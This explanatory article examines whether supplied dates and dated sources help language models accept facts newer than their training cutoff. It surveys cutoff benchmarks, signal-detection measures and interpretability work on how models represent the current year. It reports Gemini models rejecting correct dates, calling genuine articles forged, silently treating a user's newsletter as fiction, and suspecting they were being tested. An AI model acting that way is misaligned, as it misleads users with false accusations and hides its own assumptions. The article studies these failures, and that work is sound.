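# Do Supplied Dates and Dated Sources Help Language Models Accept Facts Newer Than Their Training?

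## Training cutoffs, supplied dates and the two kinds of error

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, which includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. A post-cutoff fact is a fact about an event after the cutoff, such as an election, a death, a company merger or the release of a newer model.

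People use a model for months or years after its training cutoff, so they often mention facts newer than its training data. The model can then make two kinds of error. It can reject a true report because nothing like it appeared in the training data, and some of Google's Gemini models have even rejected the date they were given. It can also accept a fabricated claim. Developers try to prevent wrongful rejections by stating today's date, reminding the model when its training data end, or giving it dated sources. These measures are worth having only if they don't cause wrongful acceptances at the same rate.

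### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a single month as the cutoff, and that month can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Models overview*, the documentation page for its Claude models, separates a training data cutoff (how far the data run) from a reliable knowledge cutoff (the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable"). In April 2026, the page gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates were July 2025 and February 2025. The two cutoffs were five months apart for both models, but they were the same for Claude Opus 4.7.

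Anthropic distinguishes a model's reliable knowledge date from its training data date, but does not always keep to this distinction. Its public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but that is the model's reliable knowledge date. For Haiku 4.5, the page lists July 2025, which is the training data date. A developer who copied both months into prompts would be giving the two models different kinds of date.

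Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, offered an early explanation of why a model's knowledge can stop before its training data do. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a given resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is low when the model predicts a text well. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they matched the mid-2019 versions most closely.

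Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that supplies much training text, contain much old material. The filters meant to remove duplicates also missed copies with only trivial differences, so outdated versions accumulated. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Models trained on the Pile, a collection whose makers deliberately gave triple weight to its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, did match that month.

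The method is a poor way to find out when a model's training data end. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. But Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of a text had left the strongest trace, and for that purpose a gap of years between the estimate and the cutoff is a finding rather than an error.

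*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models more directly, with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly falls. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the fall came in September 2023. The paper lists July 2024 as OpenAI's declared cutoff, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two falls, in February 2023 and December 2024, and its refusal rate rose from 29% before the first to 47% between them and 95% after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that separate phases of training may explain such double cutoffs. They also note that a model trained to decline questions about recent events gets the same low score as a model that has never read about them.

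The newest measurements avoid that complication because the models could not refuse to answer. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four-option questions about financial facts, drawn from a bank of 9,000 covering January 2023 to September 2026. Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% correctly for January 2025 and 27.2% for February, where guessing would yield 25%. This drop agrees with Anthropic's reliable knowledge date and falls five months before the training data cutoff, although estimates of its timing ranged from July 2024 to April 2025 when the questions were resampled.

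The measured cutoff can also be later than the stated one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did not reach their lowest accuracy until June 2026, respectively four and two months after the cutoffs OpenAI states. Part of this gap arises because Li and colleagues record the month in which accuracy finishes falling, not the month in which it starts. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy started falling in October 2025 and finished eight months later, in June 2026. A model whose accuracy declines gradually may or may not have learned a given fact from the period of decline.

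Anyone who tests models on post-cutoff facts therefore needs a safer date than the stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the release date, since a model's parameters rarely change after release. It warns, however, that a system prompt (text that a developer or software places before the conversation, usually unseen by the user) can still contain newer information. Pęzik and colleagues trust the release date less for models that outsiders can reach only through the vendor's service.

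### Telling a model what day it is

A language model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are the same whether someone runs it in the week of its release or two years later. Its only other source of information is the text of the conversation. If that text contains no date, the model can only infer the current date from its training.

A model's inferred present is near the end of its training data. van Adrichem and colleagues estimated it in two ways. They asked models for the year, and they also gave them the prompt "In [year] there" and found the first year for which "is" or "will" was a likelier next word than "was". In models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within a year of the end of the instruction-training data. This default is already out of date when a model is released. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, eight months after its measured boundary, and the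 gap grows by a month with each month of use.

A developer can write the date into the system prompt, or the chat template (code shipped with a model that formats messages into its input) can insert it automatically. A user can put it in the question, with a phrase such as "as of October 2026", or mention it earlier in the conversation. The model can also call a tool (an outside function, in this case a clock) that returns the date as text. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a set of Vietnamese tests, compared the same date in several of these positions, and the position made a difference for most models.

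A cutoff reminder is an instruction in the prompt that states when the model's training data end. A model needs both this date and today's date to work out how much it may have missed. Given only today's date, it has to rely on its own estimate of its cutoff, which for GPT-OSS-120B was two years too early. A reminder with the wrong month also causes errors, because it marks things the model has read about as things it cannot know.

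A dated source is a retrieved passage or search result given to the model with its publication or revision date. Today's date and a reminder of the training cutoff are equally relevant to every recent claim, whether true or false. A dated source may provide evidence about a specific claim by reporting the event, contradicting the claim, or showing that an older report is out of date.

### Repeating a date, using knowledge, accepting a fact

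A developer can test in three ways whether adding the date to the system prompt worked, and a model can pass one test but fail another.

Whether a model repeats a supplied date is the easiest thing to check and the least informative. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years. The year implied by the models' choice of verb tense moved to the target in only 1.7% of cases. A correct answer to "what year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that anything else in the model's output has changed.

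Models sometimes give an older answer although they have also learned the newer one, a habit called an outdated default. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Phan and Nguyen found at least 20 models whose training had covered the change. When asked plainly which province an old address belongs to, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a bare date to the question raised the figure, in the best case to 100%. A date can correct an outdated default without the model accepting anything new to it, because both answers were in the training data and the date only helps to select between them.

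A user might paste in a report that a prime minister resigned last week, after the model's training cutoff. The model has no memory of the event, so it has to decide whether to accept the claim by weighing how plausible the report is, who published it and whether its date fits. Of the three cases, only this one involves accepting a post-cutoff fact, and only here could the model accept a fabrication in the same way. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) treats false claims dated after the cutoff as a separate category because the model has "no prior to overcome". That is right for the launch of an unheard-of product, but less obviously right for the prime minister, since the training data show somebody in office and nothing about a resignation.

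When the cutoff is uncertain, an experimenter can easily mistake one of these tests for another. If the stated cutoff is four months too early, some of the facts the experimenter treats as unseen will have been in the training data. Improvement on those facts may then reflect better use of what the model already knew rather than acceptance of new facts.

### Measuring acceptance

Two rates describe how a model handles claims about recent events. The true acceptance rate is the share of genuine claims it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of fabricated claims it accepts. Evaluators have to decide in advance how to count answers such as "I cannot confirm that", because the choice will substantially change the rates for a model that hedges often.

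Neither rate means much alone. *GeoContext* (2026) observes that a model checking claims about location can avoid every mistake on the false ones by rejecting all claims, even though it cannot tell true from false. Overall accuracy is not enough either, because it doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models knew when to call a software tool. They found almost the same balanced accuracy for gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, many of them wrongly.

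Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates how well a model distinguishes genuine claims from fabrications from how readily it accepts claims in general. Accuracy combines the two. Suppose each claim produces in the model some amount of evidence that it is true. The amounts for genuine claims and for fabrications form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for fabrications centred lower. The model accepts any claim whose evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same framework for a memory test, with old and new items in place of genuine and fabricated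 claims.

Both quantities can be worked out from the two rates:

d' = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

For a share p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. In the picture, z of the true acceptance rate equals d'/2 − c, and z of the false acceptance rate equals −d'/2 − c. The formulas follow because subtracting the second from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c. A higher d' means the model is better at telling true claims from false ones. A positive c means it is reluctant to accept claims, and a negative c means it is credulous.

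The following numbers are invented. A model judges 100 genuine and 100 fabricated claims about events after its cutoff, first with no date in the prompt and then with one. The table gives two possible results of adding the date.

| | Genuine claims accepted | Fabrications accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 40 | 10 | 130 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Date added, more credulous | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
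| Date added, better discrimination | 70 | 10 | 160 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Without a date, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.03. In the credulous case, the model accepts 30 more genuine claims and 30 more fabrications, so accuracy stays at 65% while d' drops to 0.78. With only 100 claims of each kind, this drop is within sampling error (the standard error of the difference is about 0.28 if the two runs count as independent), so the careful conclusion is only that discrimination did not improve. In the other case, d' rises to 1.81, an increase of more than two and a half standard errors.

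The criterion falls in both cases because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves do. A lower c is therefore not necessarily a bad sign and has to be read together with d'. Comparing c across studies is even riskier because, as Dong and colleagues caution, a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the mix of examples in that test. When a model rejects every fabrication, neither c nor d' has a usable value, because z(0) is minus infinity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies the theory to judgments of building damage, handles this with a standard correction that moves both rates slightly away from 0 and 1.

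The credulous case has some experimental support. Dong and colleagues retrained four models to be readier to act, and found no significant change in their ability to tell when action was warranted. A date in the prompt could plausibly have a similar effect, because it removes one reason for rejecting genuine reports and fabrications alike, which is that the event seems to lie in the future. The model could still get better at telling the two apart if it notices other defects in the fabrications, or if a dated source gives it something to check them against.

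In a study that gives models only genuine facts, the number of accepted claims would rise from 40 to 70 in either case, so the results would not show which had occurred.

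## Gemini models that rejected the date they were told

A supplied date can help a model accept newer facts only if the model accepts the date. Since April 2025, users of Google's Gemini models have reported that the models often reject it. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published a test of the problem and traced much of it to one stage of training.

### Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3

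Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had access to Gemini 3 shortly before Google released it on 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account of what happened.

Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* (2025), a news item based on TechCrunch's report, gives the date he stated as 17 November. The model rejected the date and kept producing reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. When he gave it articles and images from 2025, it responded that he had made them with generative AI. It labelled real Wikipedia entries as generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

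Karpathy later realised he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he had been right.

Karpathy gave the model the date in this exchange, but the system prompt may also have supplied one. He suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with a "stale system prompt", but did not say whether that prompt contained a date. If it contained an old one, the model had two conflicting dates and followed the developer's. Otherwise, the only evidence against the date he gave came from the model's training.

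The model produced specific but false evidence that genuine documents were forged, so its reasons were useless for telling real documents from forgeries. A user who asked it to check a real report from that week could have received a detailed but wrong explanation of why the report was fake.

### Reports on Google's developer forum

Gemini 2.5 had behaved in much the same way seven months earlier. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user noticed that the model had dismissed the 2025 dates in a script's output as a probable clock error. The user then told it that the date was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, Gemini cited an "internal clock" that showed April 2024. It listed a typo as the most likely explanation for the user's date and a test of its date awareness as another possibility. It then answered that the date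 was 3 April 2024.

Another forum member pointed out that language models have no clock. The model had apparently taken the day and month from the user and the year from its training.

Others in the thread disagreed about whether AI Studio, Google's site where developers try out models, gives the model a date. One said it had done so until a few days before. Another replied that models there have no tools unless the user enables some, while the models in Gemini's consumer app can look up the date. A missing date would explain why Gemini assumed it was 2024, but not why it rejected the user's correction.

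Two users got Gemini to accept new facts while it still believed the wrong year. One showed it a picture from a security camera, then convinced it that they were somehow sending information from 2025 to a model in April 2024. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback*, the model took the user for a time traveller.

*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* describes the opposite combination. While reviewing a document, Gemini correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but flagged the document for describing events of January to March 2025 as past and recommended rewriting them as projections. It is unclear where Gemini got the date, but it evidently did not use it when judging whether those events had happened. Similarly, the models tested by van Adrichem and colleagues repeated a supplied year without changing their verb tenses.

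In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul (2026) described showing a model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug and tried to fix it, and raoul could not convince it that the year really was 2026. One reply recommended writing today's date in the prompt, which is close to what raoul had already tried.

The error can also damage work that has nothing to do with dates. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add references. All of its links led to missing pages, which it explained by saying that 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user good, current links. The user wondered whether the coding model had been trained differently. A difference in search access would be a simpler explanation, although it is unclear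 from the report what date or tools the coding model had.

### When the system prompt gives the date

Google advises developers to put the date and the cutoff in the prompt, which avoids relying on the user's word. The review of Gemini 3 also describes a case in which the model doubted a date given in the system prompt. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue, and the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the lightly summarised reasoning that Google shows to users, the model called this an "implied future date", doubted that OpenAI's GPT-5 existed and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It then returned the edits she had asked for without mentioning its doubts or that it had treated the newsletter as fiction.

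jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, collected similar reasoning from Gemini 3.0 Pro in February 2026, this time with search working. Asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, however, it had taken the 2026 dates on the search results as signs of an "alternate reality or satire". Asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections. A question about the most surprising events of 2026 led it to consider a miscalibrated system clock, a special testing mode and a request for predictions.

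One excerpt concerns the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*. Gemini's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing its ability to treat future events as real. The prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026 to make the recent results credible, but Gemini took the date as further support for its suspicion. jefftk's question contained no date, so the software had presumably supplied it.

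jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, at a cost in time and computation. In the forum cases where users supplied the date themselves, Gemini contradicted them openly. With a date in the system prompt, the doubts in these examples stayed in the reasoning. This contrast comes from a handful of uncontrolled conversations with different models and tools, but it has a practical consequence: a developer who reads only the answers may conclude that the date worked.

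In the Kirk example, the model decided to answer from the supplied material as if it described current reality. A model that does this would presumably answer from invented search results too, but nobody in these reports tested one with an invented event.

### What Google DeepMind measured

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* describes a test of what its researchers call date confusion. They wrote 800 prompts asking Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. An automated rater recorded how often the model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

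To find the cause, the researchers experimented with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this stage, after initial training on a large body of text, a developer trains the model to imitate example responses, often written by another model, called the teacher. The researchers trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, as it was before fine-tuning, on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show the habit. They changed only the responses from copy to copy.

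The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses doubted the date. The copy trained on Olmo's original example responses did not, and copies trained on responses from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, followed the same pattern. The starting model and the prompts were identical, so the difference came from the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date more often than the copy trained on its responses, so the habit persisted after the version that Karpathy tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest Gemini model in the test, so the test doesn't show whether later ones do the same.

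The researchers next looked for which responses caused the habit. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two competing responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the habit, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses for the others, the habit remained. They think it comes most strongly from responses about dates, but fits so well with the rest of Gemini's behaviour that the model adopts it even when those examples are missing. Developers who want to remove the habit may therefore need to add examples of the right behaviour, because filtering out bad ones is not enough.

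Gemini may not be unusual in rejecting the date it is told. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's smaller Gemma models and on Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about dates, but not much more than Qwen did.

### Why a model might distrust a correct date

Old training data can make a recent date unexpected, but later training seems to determine how a model responds to it. If nearly all of a model's training data comes from 2024 or earlier, a document dated 2026 looks like a mistake, a forecast or a story. This fits the forum reports, in which Gemini repeatedly attributed new dates to typos or faulty clocks. However, the copies of Gemini 3 Flash all began with the same expectations about the present, and only some went on to treat the date as doubtful.

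*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models reject true facts when a question has a particular format. It attributes such failures to accidental patterns in distinct batches of the data used after initial training. The models tested included Gemini 3, but the paper was not about dates.

Blair conjectured instead that Google had given Gemini too much reinforcement learning on tasks resembling evaluations, which led the model to expect that any given situation was a test. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and trains it to repeat the successful ones. Blair reported that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%.

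Gemini 3 Flash already doubted the date after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. This evidence from Google DeepMind counts against the simplest version of the conjecture, that the model's own reinforcement learning caused the doubt. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found more generally that models at that stage scored much like the finished versions of Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, including on how often they recognised an evaluation. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini and expect it may change in future versions. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source if an earlier model learned to doubt the date that way and then served as a teacher.

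Examples that mention simulations had no special influence either. For 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the competing responses raised the possibility of a simulation. Swapping the responses to these prompts changed date confusion no more than the researchers expected from the amount of data involved. The same was true of 540 prompts that led to role play. Reasoning text is weak evidence of what caused an answer, so when Gemini writes that it is probably in a test, it may be justifying a doubt that began with the date.

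Another conjectured cause is training against manipulation. Developers teach models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides misleading instructions in a message or document, and a model might learn from this to distrust any surprising claim about its situation. Gemini's accusations against Karpathy sound like a result of such training, but there is little other evidence for the idea. In Google DeepMind's experiment, swapping the responses to 210 prompts that at least one model had refused had no special effect on date confusion. This is only slight evidence against the conjecture, because refusing a harmful request and detecting a deception are different skills.

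Finally, the model may give little weight to what a user says. Users can be mistaken or dishonest, and developers commonly train models to rank the system prompt above the user's message. If Karpathy's system prompt contained an old date, this would explain much of his exchange. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in Blair's case Gemini also doubted dates in the system prompt. How much it contributed to the other cases is a conjecture, because nobody gave the model the same date from each source in turn.

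### Pasted evidence and fetched evidence

Karpathy's articles failed to convince Gemini, but its own search succeeded. One reason could be that the user controls what he pastes and does not control what a search engine returns. Suppose a model is deciding whether the stated date is right or the user is playing a trick. For any piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if the date is right) / P(E if the user is playing a trick)

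A determined trickster would be sure to supply convincing articles, so pasted articles are about as likely whether the date is right or wrong, and adding more barely changes the odds that it is right. A trickster would find it much harder to plant false results in a search that the model runs itself. In an invented example, the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of the date, and a trickster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of faking the search results. If the results are certain to appear when the date is right, they are 1,000 times as likely when it is right as when it is wrong, so finding them raises the odds to about 10 to 1.

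The same reasoning would explain the cases where search did not help. jefftk's Gemini was considering whether its whole environment was a simulation, and the designer of a simulation could also fake the search results, so the ratio falls back towards 1. A date in the system prompt would not help much either, since a simulation of 2026 would include a 2026 date.

Nothing shows that Gemini performs a calculation like this. It may have learned to rely on text marked as tool output because developers train models to use tools. Either way, relying on a search more than a pasted article is sensible when articles are easy to forge, but Gemini was wrong to treat a trick as far more likely than a year having passed.

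Karpathy's exchange doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because turning on search changed several things at once. The model received new evidence, the evidence came from a different source, and the software may have added instructions or a date along with the tool. The model had also refused several times earlier in the conversation, and models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies. The exchange is a single case, involving a version whose system prompt is unknown.

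A controlled test would present the same article either as a pasted message or as a search result, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and repeat each version many times. It would also need invented articles presented both ways, to show whether the model's acceptance depends on an article's content or only on its coming from the search tool.

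## What changes in a model when a prompt states the year

Some Gemini models rejected the date outright. A model can also repeat the date correctly when asked but otherwise write as if the year had not changed. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured how often this happens, then examined the models' internals to find out why.

### Two measures of the current year

The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers phrased the question ten ways, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most likely answer to each, and rounded the average to the nearest whole year.

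A model's associative year is the first year for which it is more likely to continue "In [year] there" with "is", "are" or "will" than with "was" or "were". People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", so the verb a model predicts after a year shows whether it treats that year as past.

Suppose that, of the probability a model gives these five verbs, 80% goes to the past tense for 2021, 60% for 2022 and 45% for 2023, so its associative year is 2023. A developer then tells it that the year is 2027. If the stated date changes how the model treats time in general, the model should continue "In 2025 there" with "was", and its associative year should move to 2027. If the associative year stays at 2023, the model is still writing about 2025 as the future.

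The measure does not depend much on this particular phrase. Six other sentence patterns gave consistent results, as did a set of twelve in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2015". However, the measure does not extend to facts. The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and worked out which year each answer implied. Before fine-tuning, the models gave an outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one 4% of the time. After fine-tuning, they declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time. The implied years were scattered, so even without a supplied date, these models did not treat a single year as the present in both their grammar and their facts.

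### Where each year comes from

Much of the study uses OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their training data is public, so the researchers could compare a model's two years with the text it had learned from.

The associative year comes from pre-training, the initial stage of training. OLMo2's pre-training used a large collection of web text, followed by a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In the smaller model, OLMo2-1B (one billion parameters), the associative year rose from 2021 after the first part to 2023 after the second. The year estimated by counting which tense followed "In [year] there" in the data rose similarly, from 2020 to 2024. Later fine-tuning barely changed the associative year. Across 13 models that had only been through pre-training, it differed from the true end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Experiments in *The Other Mind*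 (2025) also suggest that models form their own reference point in time.

The declarative year appears only with supervised fine-tuning. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011 but had a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions and also exposes it to a new set of years. To separate these effects, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of OLMo2-1B after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. This copy consistently gave 2021, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree. It assigned that answer a probability of only 19%, while a copy fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023 with a probability of 47.5%. When the researchers instead added a fixed number to every year in the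 data, the year the model gave moved by almost exactly that number. A model's answer to "what year is it?" therefore depends heavily on which years its developer included in a comparatively small set of examples.

### Tracing the two years inside the model

The researchers next changed OLMo2-7B's internal calculations to see which parts affected each year. A model computes a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in a text, and updates the list in a series of layers. If copying part of a list from one sentence into another changes the output in the expected way, that part helps produce the output.

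For the associative year, the researchers ran the model on pairs of sentences such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2030, there". They searched the model's internal lists of numbers for a single direction, a weighted combination of those numbers, that would switch the tense of the next verb when copied from one sentence to the other. They found one at the last token of the year, across layers 4 to 22. Copying a random direction instead produced the target tense in only 14% of cases, the share in which the tense did not need to change.

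The same swap often worked with numbers that were not years. In the early layers, copying from a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" also controlled the tense, with success rates above 90% in several layers. OLMo2-7B apparently looks up the tense that usually goes with a four-digit number, which the researchers compare to recalling a fact. If this is right, the model does not choose a tense by comparing the year in the sentence with a stored current year, which would explain why a new current year in the prompt has so little effect.

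The declarative year had no such consistent location. The researchers switched off groups of layers at one position at a time while the model responded to four kinds of prompt, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered changed with the wording. The first word was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct much of their attention to the first position whatever it contains. This method could have missed a mechanism shared by all the wordings, but any such mechanism would have to differ from the one for verb tense, which centres on the year itself.

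### Putting a different year in the prompt

To test whether a prompt can change the two years, the researchers used the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" with every target from 1900 to 2250. They compared two copies of OLMo2-1B, one fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in the system prompt throughout and the other fine-tuned without any such line.

The copy trained with a dated system prompt gave the right declarative year for 94.6% of targets, with an average error of under half a year. The copy trained without one was right for 50.7%, with an average error of almost seven years. This training evidently teaches a small model to read the year from the prompt. But it had almost no effect on verb tense, where the associative year matched the target in six cases (1.7%) with the training and five (1.4%) without it.

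Those two figures are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets, or 3.4%. Most targets were decades or centuries away from the years a developer would realistically put in a prompt, which fall shortly after the training cutoff. The study does not report the success rate for those years separately.

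The associative year was exactly right for 2029, the nearest future target with its own published result. But the associative year records only the first switch of tense, so it can be right even if the model often returns to the past tense for later years. The researchers also scored the model's tense probabilities over the whole range of years against the ideal pattern, in which every year before the target takes the past tense and every later year does not. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives both tenses equal probability for every year scores 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms). The copy trained with the dated line scored 0.91 for 2029, which is worse than having no preference and implies that it did often return to the past tense for later years.

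The researchers repeated the prompting test on larger and newer models: OLMo2-7B, four of Google's Gemma 3 models and five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Declarative year matches the prompt | Associative year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
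| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The split between stated year and verb tense is clearest in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which gave the right year for every target but almost never used tenses that matched it. Qwen3.5-27B also gave every year correctly, and its tenses matched for about 187 target years, more than half of the total, many of them necessarily remote. In at least some models, then, a prompt can change more than the year the model states.

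Size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen3.5-2B adjusted its tenses far more often than the 4B and 9B models did. In Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B, the associative year matched more often than the declarative year. The low declarative scores may partly reflect strict scoring. If a model answers 1950 to nine of the ten questions and 2024 to the other, the average is 1957 and the whole target counts as a failure. Because these models are all small or mid-sized and the pattern is so irregular, the results are a poor guide to what the largest commercial models would do.

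### Retraining the model or editing its parameters

A developer who controls the model can change its parameters as well as its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo2-1B on data with the years shifted, by amounts ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. They also tried weight editing on the model, which directly changes a small part of its parameters to replace a learned association. One edit targeted the year the model states as the current one. A separate edit targeted the tenses that go with particular years, using sentence patterns different from those in the test.

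The table gives the associative year that resulted for each target.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to verb tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

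Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the declarative year to within a year of every target, but the associative year matched its target only once. The associative year moved forward by up to about three decades and hardly moved back. Developers want to move a model's present forward, so the partial success with 2029 and 2041 is the more relevant result. But the copies tuned to those two years both scored worse than an even split on the measure of tenses across all years, so their grammar did not really fit the new present either.

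Editing the tenses brought the associative year within six years of every target and gave a nearly ideal pattern of tenses, but the same models still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. After the edit to the stated year, the model gave every target year correctly, but its associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. This is further evidence that the stated and associative years depend on different parts of the model. The researchers tested the edits separately, so they did not show whether a developer could apply both to one model without damaging it.

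### From verb tense to recent news

None of these tests asked a model to judge a news report, genuine or invented, so they don't measure how a stated date affects whether a model accepts one. A model can quickly predict the verb after "In 2026 there" from learned patterns, while judging a report can involve explicitly comparing its date with today's. A model could fail the tense test and still make that comparison correctly, or pass the test and reject a true report because the event seemed unlikely. The study does make it plausible that a model can recite a date without reasoning from it, as Gemini did when it gave the correct date and then treated events of the previous months as projections.

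Some evidence from larger models suggests a gap between reciting a date and using it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o by prompting them to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. When a question asked directly about something that had changed after that date, the models changed their answer as instructed about 82.5% of the time. When the later event affected the answer only indirectly, they did so about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after its cutoff.

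Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the wording of the instruction, while GPT-4o succeeded on 14% to 20%. Reasoning seems to let a model work out consequences of a date that it would otherwise miss. Phan and Nguyen found that when models answered without reasoning, most answers were still outdated even when the system prompt gave the current date.

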